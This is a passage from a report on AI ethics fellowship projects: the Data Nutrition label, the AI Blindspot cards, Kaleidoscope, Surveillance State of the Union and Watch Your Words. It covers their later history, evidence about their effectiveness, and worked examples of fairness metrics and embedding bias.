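The label's closest rival is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in March 2018, two months before the label paper. It proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. A datasheet answers more than fifty questions in prose about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. The first nutrition label was a quantitative complement to this. The second borrowed many of the datasheet's questions for its third pane, so the two now differ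 mostly in presentation. The label has a fixed layout, badges, and alerts for a chosen use. Li and colleagues argue that this format makes datasets easier to compare side by side, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Datasheets have become a standard reference. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) puts their citations above 2,000, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to their registries.

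### After the first round

The Initiative paid for the label's redesign through a grant that ran from July 2019 to December 2020. When the project returned for the 2021 Project Fellowship, Chmielinski, Joseph and Newman were still on the team. The team also included Matt Taylor, another 2018 cohort member, and two later recruits, Kemi Thomas and Jessica Yurkofsky. Mary Gray of Microsoft Research and Indiana University advised them.

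The Data Nutrition Project became a non-profit and found other backers. Consumer Reports gave Chmielinski a fellowship in 2022 to build the label, according to Consumer Reports' *Kasia Chmielinski*. The project's website lists a 2022 prize from the arts festival Ars Electronica and two awards from 2023. One, from the Mozilla Foundation, paid for a meeting of experts on AI auditing. The other, from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, was for work with Rotemberg on an audit framework for medical AI. The project also runs workshops for technical and non-technical groups, and in 2023 it worked with the United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange on measures of data quality.

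Chmielinski had a fellowship at Stanford to make labels for widely cited datasets on race and ethnicity, which people use for everything from policy recommendations to voter outreach. In May 2023 they turned instead to the training data of large language models. They said in the Stanford interview that November that ChatGPT and new European rules had drawn them away from the research, and that they were still looking for a way to bring demographic data back into the discussion. Stanford PACS's *DCSL Practitioner Fellows Project Showcase* (2024) lists the fellowship's results: a framework for documenting data, models and whole AI systems, a UN briefing note on AI in humanitarian work, a TED talk, and continued work on adapting the label to language datasets. It doesn't list any finished labels for race and ethnicity data.

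By 2024, only two of the five original authors, Chmielinski and Newman, were still on the team. Civic Tech Guide's *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022), a directory entry last changed in April 2025, lists the project as active. The SLICE-3D paper, which Chmielinski and Taylor wrote with dermatologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering, Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, came out that November. No publication by the project from 2026 was found.

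## What did the 2019 cohort build, and what lasted?

The 2019 cohort built four projects. AI Blindspot is a deck of prompt cards for teams that make AI systems. Kaleidoscope was about the categories such systems use to sort people and things. Surveillance State of the Union mapped who does surveillance research, and Watch Your Words dealt with bias in language software. According to the Berkman Klein Center, when the cohort presented the projects in June, Zittrain saw all four as concerned with the duties of people who were helping to deploy AI so quickly.

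Only AI Blindspot returned for the 2021 Project Fellowship, and it has the fullest later record. The Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020) mentions a cohort member who was moving into a full-time job as an ethicist at his company because of his time in Assembly.

### AI Blindspot

Ania Calderon of the Open Data Charter, Dan Taber of the job site Indeed, Hong Qu of Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Jeff Wen of Pixability made the AI Blindspot cards. They thought existing audit tools often checked one part of a system and missed harm that began elsewhere. They defined a blindspot as an oversight in a team's work that can cause unintended harm. *AI Blindspot* (Calderon, Taber and colleagues, 2019) described nine blindspots in three stages.

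| Stage | Card | Case study on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Purpose | Phone records from the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which didn't help track a virus that spreads by direct contact |
| Planning | Representative Data | A skin cancer detector that works only on light skin |
| Planning | Abusability | Foreigners who bought political ads on Facebook to influence elections |
| Planning | Privacy | Welfare applicants' data, which can end up with landlords or predatory lenders |
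| Building | Discrimination by Proxy | Amazon's hiring algorithm |
| Building | Explainability | Credit scores from a model too complex to justify them |
| Building | Optimization Criteria | A hospital's cancer screening system, tuned only for accuracy |
| Deploying | Generalization Error | Facebook's failure to catch shooting videos from head-mounted cameras |
| Deploying | Right to Contest | A murder defendant's challenge to DNA-matching software |

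Each card also lists steps to consider and the kinds of people to consult. A blank "joker" card is for a problem that isn't in the deck.

A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions can discriminate by gender even if the team deletes the gender column, because other information can reveal gender, just as a zip code can reveal race. The Discrimination by Proxy card gives the example of Amazon's algorithm, which never received gender as a feature but learned from past hiring to mark down résumés with words like "women's", as in the name of a team. The card recommends examining the company's hiring history, removing features that correlate with a vulnerable group, and testing the results for each group.

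The card doesn't specify a test, so the team has to choose one, and it could compare shortlisting rates. If the model shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women, the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. U.S. employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Removing features is difficult because many useful facts about an applicant correlate at least slightly with gender.

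The Optimization Criteria card is about what the team counts as success. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a model that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. The card recommends watching several measures that balance different kinds of error, and gives the F1 score as an example:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants who are shortlisted. A model that rejects everyone has a recall of zero and an F1 score of zero. If there are 50 suitable applicants and a model shortlists 60 people, 30 of them suitable, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.55. But the F1 can be fairly high even when the model misses most of the suitable women, so the team should calculate it separately for women and men. And if "suitable" just means that a manager hired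 similar people before, a high F1 only shows that the model reproduces the managers' choices well.

The Right to Contest card would have the company explain rejections and give applicants a way to dispute them. It also suggests telling people how they could change their data to get a better result. That advice is useful to someone rejected for lacking a certificate, but not to someone rejected because their résumé mentions a women's team.

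The team tried the cards out in October 2019 at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's annual festival. The workshop slides, AI Blindspot's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities* (2019), contain a worked example on YouTube's recommendations, followed by two 20-minute exercises. One is on HireVue, whose software assesses job interviews, and the other is on face recognition at border crossings. Calderon and Qu also presented the cards in Oxford on 29 October, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI Blindspot* (2019).

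All four makers came back in 2021, with Kade Crockford of the ACLU as their adviser. By then they also wanted to help people who don't build AI understand what automated decisions do to vulnerable communities.

The best evidence on how the AI Blindspot cards work comes from four online workshops in spring 2023, reported in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024). Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues chose the cards and a Nokia toolkit from more than 60 toolkits. One criterion was evidence of recent use, such as inclusion in practitioners' resource lists, so the cards had some following four years after the program.

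Sixteen students and one postdoctoral researcher each imagined working on a chatbot that helps people manage their health, and listed what the team should do to make it responsible. They came up with 77 ideas using AI Blindspot and 153 using Nokia's toolkit, and had more with Nokia's whichever toolkit they used first. But the comparison favors Nokia because participants had 20 of its cards and only seven from AI Blindspot. That is about eight ideas per card for Nokia and eleven for AI Blindspot. Two of the four researchers also worked at Nokia Bell Labs.

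Every participant in the study liked AI Blindspot's examples and recommendations, which Nokia's toolkit lacked, although one felt that a case study could "pigeon-hole" people into a single view of the problem. Nine thought the cards suited solo work better than teamwork, even though the deck was meant to start conversations. But the participants had brainstormed alone and could only guess how a team would use it. A few found the advice vague or overwhelming. One answered the repeated question of whether they had considered something with "no, and I didn't have time to". The study didn't follow a real product, so it can't show whether the cards prevent harm.

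Another weakness is common among AI ethics toolkits. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) reviewed 27 of them and, as Sadek and colleagues summarize it, found that they encourage developers to involve the people affected but give little help in finding and engaging them. Six of the nine original AI Blindspot cards list "affected communities" among the people to consult, but a programmer with a deadline may not know whom to contact.

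The deck changed after 2019. AI Blindspot's website now has eleven cards and a fourth stage, monitoring. The two new cards are Consultation, which covers public participation at every step, and Oversight, which calls for a diverse body with formal authority because principles and policies "are futile unless monitored and enforced". Oversight partly addresses Ochigame's complaint about voluntary ethics, although companies are still free to ignore the card. The additions came after the MozFest workshop and before the 2023 study, which used cards from the monitoring stage. The site was still online in July 2026, and the cards' open license lets anyone adapt them. But the team's last dated public event was the showcase in May 2021, and there is no clear sign that anyone still maintains the deck.

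### Kaleidoscope

AI Blindspot, like the dataset label from 2018, helps a team check a system for problems. Kaleidoscope focused on the categories a system uses and was built around positionality, the social and political standpoint that shapes how a person classifies the world. On the project's website, the Kaleidoscope team argued that AI systems inherit the standpoint of whoever chose their categories and labeled their data. The team concluded that no single system could be "unbiased" for everyone, and that designers should try to fit a system to the place where people will use it.

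The website's simplest example is a tomato. Botanists call it a fruit and nutritionists call it a vegetable. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the nutritionists, and ImageNet, a large image collection that researchers use to train classifiers, files it under "misc". Someone building a fruit-and-vegetable classifier has to pick one of these answers, and the best choice depends on whether the user is a botanist or a cook.

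The team also used a medical example with more at stake, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to code diagnoses. The ICD has separate codes for legal and illegal abortion, according to Kaleidoscope's *Presentation by Elizabeth Dubois at Assembly 2019 Showcase* (2019). The same procedure can therefore get a different label on each side of a border, or in the same hospital after the law changes.

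Kaleidoscope had three steps: uncovering positionality, working with it, and embedding it in workflows. The website has little detail beyond these names, but the abortion codes show how the steps could work. For example, a model that predicts complications after an abortion might be trained in a country where illegal abortions are usually unsafe.

1. Uncovering: the developers notice that the code reflects what legislators decided as well as what happened to the patient.
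2. Working with it: they ask what the code means where the hospital is. In the first country, "illegal" is a good warning sign. In a country where people can get safe abortion pills illegally, it says much less about danger. The developers could replace the code with details of how the abortion took place, or retrain the model on local records.
3. Embedding: they write the decision down and make someone responsible for revisiting it when the law changes or another hospital wants the model.

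A classification can also leave things out. The team noted that a doctor couldn't use the ICD to record that a patient had no electricity or refrigerator, which can make it impossible to store insulin. A model trained only on these codes can't account for this.

One objection is that some errors are mistakes from any standpoint. If a tired worker labels an apple "tomato", the label is wrong for both the botanist and the cook. A face detector that misses people with dark skin is also wrong from any standpoint, because nobody seriously disputes that they have faces. Kaleidoscope partly conceded this. It objected to treating *all* disagreement between labelers as human error, and said that developers needed to distinguish errors from differences in standpoint.

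This is easier said than done. Developers could ask labelers to recheck and explain their choices. Most slips will then disappear, while differences of standpoint will tend to persist, often along lines such as profession or nationality. The test isn't perfect, since people trained on the same faulty manual will also stick to the same wrong answer.

The claim is strongest when it is about choosing categories. Once a team has chosen them, there are right and wrong answers. Even the choice isn't arbitrary, since a scheme that lumps bacterial and viral infections together is worse for prescribing antibiotics, whoever designed it. "Fit the context" is also a problem as a standard because the context may be unjust. A model that matches a prejudiced employer's outlook fits its context. Kaleidoscope's approach can reveal the standpoint, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

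The team held a workshop on healthcare at the Berkman Klein Center on 3 June 2019, ten days before the showcase, with case studies on patient care, medical imaging and precision medicine. In January 2020 it ran a tutorial at the leading academic conference on fairness in computing. The presenters (Deley, Moss et al., 2020) included three members of the Assembly cohort: Christine Kaeser-Chen of Google Research, Elizabeth Dubois of the University of Ottawa, and Friederike Schüür of the health company Cityblock.

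No later event by the team has turned up. Dubois's research group, the Pol Comm Tech Lab, still lists the project under *Other recent work* on a page marked 2025, but the entry covers no work after the 2019 program.

Other researchers have pursued the idea, although it isn't clear that they got it from Kaleidoscope. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, adapted methods from qualitative research so that data scientists could discuss and disclose their judgment calls. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* used interviews and observation to study the freelancers and outsourcing staff who label images. It found that their standpoints affected their decisions, and that social biases could result when clients' instructions ignored this. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticized machine learning's reliance on American racial categories,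 which don't carry over well to Europe. These works support the claim that categories and labels depend on where they come from, but they don't show that Kaleidoscope's three steps produce better systems.

### Surveillance State of the Union

This project's team wanted researchers who think of their work as theoretical to see how research on surveillance could hurt people. It also wanted to reach tech workers, journalists and military decision-makers. The project's main example was Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state has used surveillance to suppress the Uyghur minority. The Berkman Klein Center's account doesn't identify the cohort members on the team.

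The team began mapping the research network by combining government contracts, co-authored papers and public releases, which each show a different kind of link. For example, a contract might connect a university to a U.S. agency that pays for surveillance research, a paper might connect the same university to a Chinese company, and a press release might connect that company to the police in Xinjiang. A map combining all three would show the whole chain, which no single document does.

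The main result reported in July 2019 was that some universities that collaborated on surveillance research with U.S. state funding also had links to similar research by Chinese companies implicated in Xinjiang. The Berkman Klein Center did not name the universities or companies, or say how many there were.

A co-authored paper linking a university to a company is good evidence that particular people worked together on a particular subject. It isn't evidence that the company put the result into a product, that the product reached Xinjiang, or that the university's researchers knew what the company sold. A co-author may be a former student who took a job at the company before the paper came out. Large universities also publish with many companies, so a few links to implicated ones may not be unusual. A fair test would compare them with links to similar companies that had no role in Xinjiang.

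The absence of a link also proves little, because computer vision researchers publish most of their methods openly and a company can use a paper without contacting its authors. A map based on co-authorship therefore overstates the role of some universities and omits others.

Later investigators used more direct evidence. Kalluri and Agnew (2023) traced computer vision papers into surveillance patents. A patent that builds on a paper shows that someone wanted to use the research for surveillance, but not that anyone installed the result. Procurement records can give better evidence of actual use. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes a 2024 government contract for technology that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew compliance at vocational schools in the Uyghur region. The specified equipment included American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware. The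 chips were below the threshold for U.S. export controls on AI chips, so the contract exposed a gap in the rules, which is more useful for a policymaker to know than which university's name is on a paper.

The 2019 team also had government contracts among its sources and might have reached similar findings with more time. In a July 2019 post, the last dated trace of the project, the visualization was a work in progress and the team promised a set of short case studies. No published case studies have turned up, nor has a copy of the visualization or the code.

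### Watch Your Words

The Watch Your Words team was worried about software that processes language, which people increasingly had to deal with to get a job, medical care, schooling or government services. Most developers of these applications built them on ready-made language models instead of training their own. The team argued that the discussion of bias had to reach these developers as well as machine learning researchers.

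At the time, many applications relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. If "engineer" appears more often near "he" than near "she" in the source text, the numbers reflect that. A developer who uses them can then build a biased product without handling the source text directly.

A toy example shows how. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for technical content and one for association with men. A job ad for an engineer comes out as (0.9, 0.4). Two equally skilled applicants have résumés at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.2), and the second mentions a women's college. A screening program might rank them by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

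similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

The first résumé scores 0.98 and the second 0.80. The difference comes entirely from the second number, which the developer never asked for and probably doesn't know about. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled numbers, so the problem is much harder to see.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the project, the team presented evidence of such biases, defined the harms to vulnerable groups and suggested ways to reduce them. The summary doesn't list the evidence, the remedies or the team members. Other sources from the period describe the concern more concretely. In Motherboard's *Algorithms Have Nearly Mastered Human Language. Why Can't They Stop Being Sexist?*, the researcher Maria De-Arteaga said that biased embeddings are useful for studying how texts portray women, but that when a developer uses them as a dictionary,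 "you're considering bias as truth". *Racial Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Shearer, Martin and colleagues, 2019) warned governments that if opinion-tracking tools and chatbots for citizens' questions worked less well for some racial groups, they could make governments less responsive to the people they already served badly.

A developer who can't retrain the model can still test the finished application. In the hiring example, the developer could submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name or the college, and compare the scores. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals, but it only catches differences that someone thinks to test.

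Large general-purpose language models now do many of the jobs for which developers in 2019 combined embeddings with their own programs, and a developer can often get a working application just by writing instructions. AI companies also train these models to avoid openly offensive or stereotyped answers. That makes crude bias rarer, but a small, consistent difference in how a model rates two similar applicants is easy to miss in fluent text. Developers usually know even less about the training data than they did in 2019, so the problem the team chose has lasted. No separate website for the project can still be found, and the last dated mention of it is the same July 2019 post.
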